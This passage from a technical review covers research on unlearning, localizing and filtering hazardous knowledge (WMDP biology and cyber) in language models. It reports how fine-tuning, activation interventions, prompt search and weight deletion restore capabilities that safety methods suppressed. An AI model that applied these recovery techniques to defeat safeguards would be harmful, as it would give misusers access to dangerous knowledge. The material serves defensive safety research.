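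To score the results, Lee and colleagues measured how much of an answer the model could complete by itself. A model that needs only the first tenth of the answer to supply the rest scores 0.9. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve, where higher is better. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

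| Unlearning method | Llama, right region | Llama, other region | OLMo, right region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the answers (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Treat the answers as bad examples (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Scramble the internal states (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

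Editing the right region works better in four of the eight comparisons, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The differences are also not significant on a second measure, which compares forgetting at the point where general usefulness has fallen by 5%.

Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct unlearning method, in case the usual ones were too imprecise to benefit from knowing the location. They trained each MLP block to reproduce the outputs it had given before the model saw the forget data. The other region could do this about as well as the region that stored the facts. They conclude that there may be no single set of weights that must change for a model to forget.

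That conclusion is sound for the behaviour Lee and colleagues measured. But when they trained the other region, they left unchanged every value vector that had learned the forget data. The model still passed the test, presumably because the newly trained vectors cancelled the effect of the unchanged ones. That looks like suppression, which they couldn't distinguish from removal using output-based scores.

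Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that ordinary training changes all of a model's weights at once, so knowledge acquired that way may not behave like knowledge confined to a chosen tenth of the model's value vectors.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and offer an explanation. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLP blocks in fairly early layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the vector for the name (lookup). Later components move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer (readout). Methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer tend to favour the readout components. In the second toy model, an experimenter using such a method would similarly find unit G and miss the units that held the facts.

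Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers without relying on the model's answer, they trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The data covered 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. The probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. The researchers took the MLP blocks in those layers as the place where the model looks up the sport.

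Probes need a small set of possible answers, so they don't work for a mixed collection of facts. For CounterFact, the collection that Hase and colleagues used, Guo and colleagues instead worked backwards from the answer. They first found the readout components, which are the heads and MLP blocks that act directly on the final answer. They then looked for earlier MLP blocks that affect the answer through those components, and treated these as the lookup layers.

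After choosing the layers, the researchers fine-tuned only those layers to make the model forget or change the facts, while training it to keep other facts and its general language ability. They repeated this with components chosen by causal tracing, with components chosen by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), and with the whole model.

### Changing the format of the question

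In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the models to forget that the basketball players play basketball. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the same players, with four sports as the options. A model that had only learned not to complete the original sentence might still pick the right option.

| Weights trained | Right answer, original prompt | Right answer, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
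|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching gives the clearest example of failure. The model appears to forget perfectly on the original prompt, with no harm to other athletes, yet it still picks the right sport for three-quarters of the players when the question changes form. The causal tracing result is harder to interpret because that model had not fully forgotten the answers on the original prompt either.

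Training the lookup layers worked best, but training the whole model did almost as well. A model that knew nothing about the players would pick the right option about 25% of the time, so a score of 11.0% means the model was avoiding it. Every player in the forget data plays basketball and none of the other athletes does, so a model could do well on both tests by never answering "basketball".

A second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. The experimenters picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and assigned each one a wrong sport, so a model had to learn something about the particular athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

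On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions. It generally did best on reworded prompts too, but editing randomly chosen components worked at least as well when the facts were edited in successive batches. Reworded prompts are the easier test, because the model still has to complete a sentence in much the same way.

Guo and colleagues also tried something closer to deletion, training a mask that sets some weights to zero and changes nothing else. The mask could make the models fail on basketball players in the original format whichever components it was confined to, but the failure carried over to multiple choice only when the mask was confined to the lookup layers. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for a developer who intends to delete weights. But the mask was trained, so the result is not evidence that zeroing the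 weights with the highest attribution scores would have the same effect.

### Retraining on half the facts

Guo and colleagues tested whether facts were still in the edited models' weights by retraining the models on the correct sports for half of the 16 or 64 athletes and testing them on the other half. The retraining data contain nothing about the second half, so if the models again give the right answers for those athletes, the information was probably never removed.

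As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back when the components were chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when the lookup layers were used. If these figures are raw accuracies, the lookup result shows no sign of recovery, because guessing among three sports would be right about 33% of the time.

However, the method looks better against causal tracing than it does against simpler baselines. Guo and colleagues describe several of these baselines as competitive on this test, including training the whole model, all the MLP blocks, or a random set of MLP blocks. So the relearning result is good evidence against choosing weights by causal tracing, but much weaker evidence that a developer needs to find the lookup layers.

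The test also clearly separated the methods on only one task. When the forget data covered every athlete in one sport, all the models returned to 100%, because they could learn the answer for the rest from half of the players. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, wherever the experimenters had edited it.

Probes of the models' internal states gave similar results. After editing based on causal tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. The probe identified it least often after editing in the lookup layers, although in Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model lowered the probe's accuracy about as much.

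*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports the general idea with different evidence. In two models, it identifies "concept vectors", sets of weights that encode particular concepts, and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

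### How much the two sides disagree

There is little disagreement about causal tracing. Hase and colleagues found that it doesn't predict where edits succeed, and Guo and colleagues found that edits based on it often do no better than edits to the whole model.

The two sides of the debate over location mostly measure different things. Lee and colleagues scored their models on recall of the answers and on general usefulness, and found no benefit from training the right weights. Guo and colleagues also found that all choices of location did about equally well when they tested edited facts in the format used for training. They found differences when they changed the format or retrained the model, but Lee and colleagues' main comparison included neither test. Location quite possibly has no effect on whether a model stops giving an answer, but some effect on how easily the answer comes back.

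Location also means different things in the two studies. Lee and colleagues spread both of their regions across every layer, so even the "wrong" region included about a tenth of the value vectors in whichever layers look up facts. Guo and colleagues trained whole MLP blocks in a run of early layers. For CounterFact, their lookup layers contained 1.13 billion weights, which is not a small set of units. Their results suggest that the stage of processing matters, but don't identify particular neurons that hold a fact.

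One direct way to settle the matter would be to run Guo and colleagues' relearning test on Lee and colleagues' models, in which the facts are confined to known weights. If the facts returned faster after unlearning in the wrong region than after unlearning in the right one, location would matter for removal even though it did not affect the original scores.

### From single facts to skills

Hase and colleagues warn that short English prompts about a subject and its attributes test a basic form of knowledge, and that other forms may behave differently. The methods also depend on these simple prompts, because causal tracing requires a subject to add noise to and a definite answer to look for, and probes require a short list of possible answers. It isn't obvious where an experimenter would add noise in a request to plan an experiment or debug a program.

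A hazardous subject also involves many facts, and the 652 facts in GPT-J peaked at layers throughout the model. Even a method that located each fact perfectly might therefore select most of the network when applied to thousands of them. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured the causal effects of whole weight matrices on WMDP questions and found some concentration. The top 20% of matrices accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect in three models, with the rest spread over a long tail. Training a selected 1% of the weights in Qwen3 8B lowered its average WMDP score from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of its general performance. This limited side effects, but the score was still well above chance, and further training could partly restore the capability.

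Zeroing the coding region that Kum and colleagues identified damaged coding far more than zeroing its matched control. This apparent contradiction of the findings above probably arises because zeroing is a fixed operation, whereas unlearning and editing use training, which can search for whatever change produces the desired result.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that measured location predicted how well a simple edit worked, but not how well the best edit found by training worked. They edited for truthfulness, which is a general behaviour and so closer to a skill than a fact is. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with seven billion weights, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. When Wang and Veitch did this at random heads, it worked much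 less well and often had no noticeable effect. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training without any restriction on the heads. When they edited one head at a time, five of the 24 they tried at random worked equally well, although the probes had marked none of the five as important.

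So an ablation can correctly identify units that a skill currently depends on, even though training may be able to produce the same behaviour through many others. This is a problem for a developer who deletes units from a model and then publishes its weights, because anyone who wants the capability back can train the model. However, Wang and Veitch strengthened a behaviour in an intact model. Rebuilding one after a deletion is harder, and how much harder probably depends on how much of the underlying knowledge the deletion left behind.

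## Hazardous knowledge suppressed after training

Post-hoc unlearning is the main alternative to deleting units from a finished model. The developer keeps every unit and trains the model until it stops answering questions on the hazardous subject. This takes little compute and lowers WMDP scores much further than any selective deletion described so far, so deleting units is worthwhile only if its effect lasts longer.

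### Scrambling one layer

The best-known method for suppressing hazardous knowledge is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. On hazardous text, RMU trains a chosen layer so that its activations (the vectors it passes on for each token) are close to one fixed, random vector, which later layers can't use. On ordinary text, it trains the layer to keep its old activations.

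Each goal has its own term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average over tokens t of hazardous text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t of ordinary text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the layer's activation for token t in the model being changed, and M₀(t) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The random vector u has length 1, c scales it, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked as well.

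In Zephyr 7B they applied the loss at layer 7 and trained only the MLP weights in layers 5 to 7. The hazardous text came from biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. These were the results in 2024:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
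| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but it lost much more in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. Its score on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, although college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

Several other tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Scores also fell on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had considered too sensitive to publish. Probes of the treated models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded quickly on the original Yi 34B but still failed on the treated model after 50 times as many steps.

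But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a treated model on the hazardous cybersecurity text restored its score. The model could have relearned the knowledge from that text, so this result alone doesn't show that the knowledge had survived.

### Recovery from harmless text

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) avoided this ambiguity by also fine-tuning treated models on text with little connection to the test questions. The paper compared RMU with NPO, which treats hazardous answers as bad examples, and with DPO, which it used as ordinary safety training to make the model prefer a refusal. The table shows WMDP biology scores for Zephyr 7B, which scored 64.4% before treatment. The shares are calculated from the scores as they were for the toy models.

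| Treatment | Score after treatment | Share removed | Score after brief harmless fine-tuning | Share still removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 88% | 61.6% | 7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 89% | 52.7% | 30% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 93% | 57.0% | 19% |

The fine-tuning in the table used only a handful of examples. Fine-tuning on a larger set of harmless examples, still tiny for model training, fully restored the capability in all three models.

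The DPO row shows why the first score is such poor evidence. Nobody expects refusal training to erase knowledge, yet DPO produced the lowest WMDP score of the three. It also did more damage to general ability, lowering MMLU by about eight points, but a developer who looked only at WMDP would have concluded that it removed the most knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the RMU model's full score, 64.7%, by intervening on its activations without changing any weights, so the answers must still have been in the treated weights. An improved prompt search raised the treated model's score to 53.9%, which shows that the earlier search failed because it was too weak. Deleting the 0.9% of weights that the suppression depended on raised the score to 54.0%, so deleting units can evidently restore a hazardous capability as well as damage one.

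### Testing facts that the retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. A model that knows the World Health Organization dates from 1948 would have slightly different weights if the true year had been 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights no longer depend on which year was true:

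I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a retraining test like the one Guo and colleagues used on athletes. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. They measured

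recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The facts came from history, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU. The recovery is slightly smaller when measured above chance. For example, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which restores about four-fifths of the original's margin above chance.

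Retraining brought back most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

They also built a case in which they knew the knowledge was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. The model's score on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

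As in the second toy model, damage along the path from question to answer lowered the score but left the facts intact. RMU's loss likewise requires only that one layer produce unusable activations on hazardous text. In Zephyr, RMU doesn't change any weights after layer 7, so those weights still encode whatever they did before.

For invented facts that a model learned through ordinary fine-tuning, recovery rates fell below 35% with two of the three methods, roughly what guessing would give, but stayed high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining, its initial training on a vast collection of text. Experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning, including Lee and colleagues' work on invented authors, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology.

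The retraining test could also miss hidden knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different way, because retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test requires facts that can be learned independently, so it doesn't work for a skill such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

### Unlearning methods in 2025 and 2026

Later methods are more selective but still not durable. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) introduce K-FADE in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. It takes a few large, carefully calculated steps to make hazardous text less likely while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. They compared it with RMU and a third method, ELM. All three lowered Zephyr's biology score from 64.3% to about 30%, but none withstood fine-tuning. K-FADE changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions the least.

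K-FADE changed MLP blocks in layers 3 to 6, and RMU changed layers 5 to 7. These are roughly the layers where Guo and colleagues' models retrieved facts about athletes. If Zephyr retrieves biology facts in similar layers, training roughly the right layers is not enough to make unlearning last.

McKinney and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for companies that keep control of their weights. The company saves the change that unlearning made and adds it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

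new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Adding the change back after fine-tuning restored some of the suppression, most of all with K-FADE, and adds almost no overhead. It doesn't help once the weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes the model has no reason to do it.

Other recent work tries to make relearning harder. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against full fine-tuning on hazardous biology text. Some slowed relearning under gentle training settings, but none prevented it when the experimenters tried a wider range of settings. RMU's effect also fades in mixture-of-experts models, as a later section describes.

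Unlearning methods differ in how much knowledge returns after retraining, even when the models start with similar scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to versions of a model with nearly identical scores on the forgotten material. Adding MCU, the technique the paper proposes, consistently reduced how much returned. Testing the models only before retraining would not have shown this improvement.

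*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports the most promising recent result. With NPO, Zephyr's biology accuracy rose from 26% to 51% after three training passes on a small set of hazardous examples, and to 63% with more examples. With the new method, accuracy was still 26% after the three passes. However, the largest set had only a few dozen examples, so the method has not been tested against anything like a determined attempt to restore the knowledge.

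Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, guide unlearning by locating the attention heads associated with hazardous knowledge. They train a scaling factor for each dimension of every attention head's output while the model learns to predict hazardous text, and select the heads whose factors grow largest. They then combine RMU's loss with disturbances to those heads. The treated model resisted fine-tuning on small hazardous datasets better than models treated with RMU, NPO or DPO.

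This doesn't establish that the choice of heads caused the improvement. Tian and Zhou also tested a version that disturbs every layer, but it used a different unlearning loss, so the comparison changes two things at once. They also selected heads by how much amplifying each one helps the model predict hazardous text, not by how much the model depends on that head. Bair and colleagues had searched for heads that the model depends on for WMDP and found only universal ones.

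Many of these methods may teach a model to fail when it recognises a hazardous subject, rather than remove what it knows about that subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work in which words from the hazardous material made a treated model answer harmless questions badly. McKinney and colleagues similarly saw models treated with RMU and K-FADE produce gibberish on texts that mentioned viruses or hacking. If a model has learned to fail in this way, further training only has to break the link between recognising the subject and failing, which would explain why training on harmless text is often enough to do so.

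### Models that never learned the subject

The alternative is to keep hazardous material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with the same architecture from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others learned from text with most documents related to biological threats removed.

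The filter's first stage checked each training document against a blocklist of key terms, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of those terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier judged from their content whether to remove them. More than 90% of documents did not need the second stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

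O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the higher-quality text in the final phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of the text. Neither filter noticeably reduced performance on unrelated subjects.

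The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP biology. The filtered models scored roughly at chance on a version that doesn't list the possible answers. On the multiple-choice version, they answered slightly more questions correctly than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles activations related to the hazardous subject. A developer who compared only multiple-choice scores would have preferred circuit breaking.

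Fine-tuning reversed that ranking. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

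The amount of retraining was about 600 times what Roland and colleagues used in their hostile test, but only about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think good hazardous text may be harder to obtain than computing power, but did not test this.

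Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve general biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, although commercial models are much larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford also found token filtering ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

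### Filtering as the reference standard

A filtered model shows what it costs to learn the subject for the first time, so it is the standard for judging whether a deletion has removed knowledge. If a developer has deleted units from one model and trained a second without the hazardous text, both can receive the same retraining on n tokens:

knowledge left over(n) = score of the cut model − score of the filtered model.

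The two models should be the same size and otherwise have the same training. If the difference stays near zero as n grows, the deletion left nothing that helps the model relearn the subject. If the cut model recovers much faster, the knowledge was only suppressed, even if the model scored very low at first.

Neither filtering study included a model with deleted units, and none of the ablations of heads, neurons or weights in earlier sections included a filtered model, so these studies don't show where a model with deleted units would fall between RMU and filtering. A deletion that lowered the WMDP score to 30% without harming MMLU would only match what RMU did in 2024.

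Filtering is an imperfect standard because some hazardous text always gets through. The next section discusses experiments on this problem that use missing labels. Filtering also works better for some capabilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request.

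### When the user supplies the information

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about hazardous biology and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from their training data, but they could still read a scientific passage, relate it to a question and draw a conclusion. Software that searches the web and adds the results to the prompt would help a filtered model in the same way.

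Deleting units has the same limitation. Even if a developer found and zeroed every weight that stores facts about viruses, the model could still get those facts from a document in the prompt, using the same attention heads and MLP blocks it uses to read anything else. Deleting those heads and blocks too would prevent this, but it would also ruin the model for everyone.

Methods that scramble activations have an advantage when the prompt supplies hazardous information, because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models failed questions whose answers were in the prompt. The combination protected better than either method alone, though it would also stop a vaccine researcher from using the model to read the same papers. The protection against supplied information came from circuit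 breaking, which fine-tuning can undo. None of the models, including those with both safeguards, resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

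## Hazardous knowledge confined to removable modules during pretraining

Filtering keeps most hazardous knowledge out of a model, but the developer has to recognise the hazardous text, and each version of the model needs its own training run. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid both problems by training one model on all the text and controlling which weights learn from the hazardous part, so that a developer can delete those weights from the public version. Because the developer chose the units before training began, nobody has to search the finished model for the ones behind a capability.

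### Choosing which weights learn from a text

Every training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts some text, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient of the error for each weight. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient masking blocks some of those moves, depending on what the text is about. In its simplest form, training on text x changes weight θⱼ by

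Δθⱼ = −η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ,

where L(x) is the error, η sets the size of the step, and the mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if the weight may learn from x and 0 if it may not.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general version of this method. Its masks don't change the forward pass, so the whole network can help predict the text of a virology paper even if training on that paper updates only a few neurons.

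The main test used simple children's stories and a model with 28 million weights. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and the aim was a model that predicts such stories badly. The experimenters added neurons to several layers, steered what the model learned from the forest stories into those neurons, and deleted them after training. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

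When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles one layer, once the experimenters accounted for general damage to the model. But when some forest stories had no label, gradient routing beat filtering before and after the retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew as the experimenters routed more text.

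Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine virology knowledge in a model with 700 million weights. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the prediction error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology papers (by 1.69). After 32 steps of repair on web text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two hazardous documents, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. This suggests that the method did separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge, although retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

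### Absorption

The advantage with missing labels is surprising, because the mask does nothing to unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled text builds features in the designated neurons that are useful for the whole subject. Those neurons are also active when the model reads unlabelled text on the subject, and they reduce its errors there. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less of the subject.

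The size of the effect follows from how language models train. If a model assigns probability p to the correct next token, the gradient of the error with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. Suppose a model would assign the correct word in an unlabelled virology paper a probability of 0.1 without its designated neurons and 0.8 with them (these numbers are invented). The designated neurons then reduce the gradient from 0.9 to 0.2, so the general weights get less than a quarter of the training signal they would otherwise get for that word.

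Two of Cloud and colleagues' results fit this account. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed what the model learned from the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens for Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento also lined up with that dimension, although nobody had routed them. They also tested DEMix, an older design in which each layer has one expert for the forest stories and another for all other text, and runs only one of them at a time. DEMix failed whenever labels were missing, because the forest expert never ran on unlabelled stories and so could not reduce the errors there.

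### Deleting Spanish

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published an improved method called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) in December 2025. It sets aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Designated weights in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | on | designated weights only |
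| Labelled harmless | set to zero | all the others |
| No label | on | all weights |

Setting the designated weights to zero on harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without them. On hazardous text, SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the general weights. The older method masked the gradients of a layer's outputs, which also distorted the gradients that reached earlier layers and still let hazardous text change some of the general weights.

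Shilov and colleagues ran a test in which they knew every story's true label. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to delete its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons to hold that knowledge. They withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories.

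With filtering, even a small share of unlabelled Spanish was enough for the model to learn a good deal of the language. With SGTM, the loss of Spanish faded much more slowly. To put a number on this, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and defined

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to predict Spanish equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training.

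When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%, compared with 100% for filtering by definition. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was consistently higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had eight million weights. A small percentage of a large collection can still be a lot of text, since 965,000 tokens is nearly twice as many as Roland and colleagues used for their hostile fine-tuning.

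Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by running stories through a trained model without masks and measuring the size of the gradients in each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the designated weights, while English stories produced larger gradients in the others. However, in the general weights, the gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

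SGTM performed worse in English than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English performance was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. Spanish is also easy to separate, because many of its words never occur in English stories.

### Deleting biology from a model of Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from other text. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so the labels were naturally imperfect.

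They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It scored between the two on the neighbouring subjects, so it had kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. SGTM reduced general performance about as much as training an ordinary model with 5% less compute would.

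Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (post-hoc unlearning) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took about two-thirds as much biology text as learning it the first time, compared with a tenth for RMU. By the standard used here, that is close to actual removal.

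Some of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance matched SGTM's. In the later stages, the SGTM model recovered at the same pace as the weakly filtered one. SGTM is therefore probably about as durable as removing the labelled biology articles.

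### A module for each subject

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, with and without one subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, allows for several subjects that a developer can remove independently. It adds neurons to the MLP block in every layer, in one small group per subject. The output of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), over the added modules i,

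where E₁ is the main MLP block, or core, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and the switch mᵢ is 1 or 0. A module consists of its groups of neurons in all the layers, under one switch.

The training rules are looser than SGTM's. On text about subject i, the core and module i both run. Training on this text always updates the module, and it updates the general weights (which include the core, attention heads and embeddings) with a probability that the developer sets. Training on general text always updates the general weights. Occasionally, one randomly chosen module also runs and is updated, so that the model performs steadily whichever modules are on.

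In the main experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the dual-use text, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen while the model learns from such text. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that performance improved on everything, including the subjects they wanted to remove, when they raised the probability of the general weights learning from text on those subjects from 0 to 1. A developer who wants a thorough deletion therefore has to accept a slightly worse model.

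How often modules are randomly activated on general text also matters. Roland and colleagues found that if they never switched a module on for general text, having one on later interfered with ordinary predictions, but if they always switched one on, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

### What a compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues report every result as a compute ratio. Their baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the text. They record its error on each subject throughout training and fit a curve to it,

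L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. For any other model, they use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same error, and calculate

compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to reach the model's error / steps in the baseline's full training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and that a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps. The GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6.

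Error falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last 40% of the steps bring only a small improvement, and this result doesn't mean that 40% of the virology is gone. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, the error at step 6,000 is only 5% higher than at the end. A ratio of 0.1 would mean an error about 26% higher. A model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and general science, so a ratio of zero isn't a realistic target and the useful comparison is with a filtered model.

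### Four subjects in a model with 800 million weights

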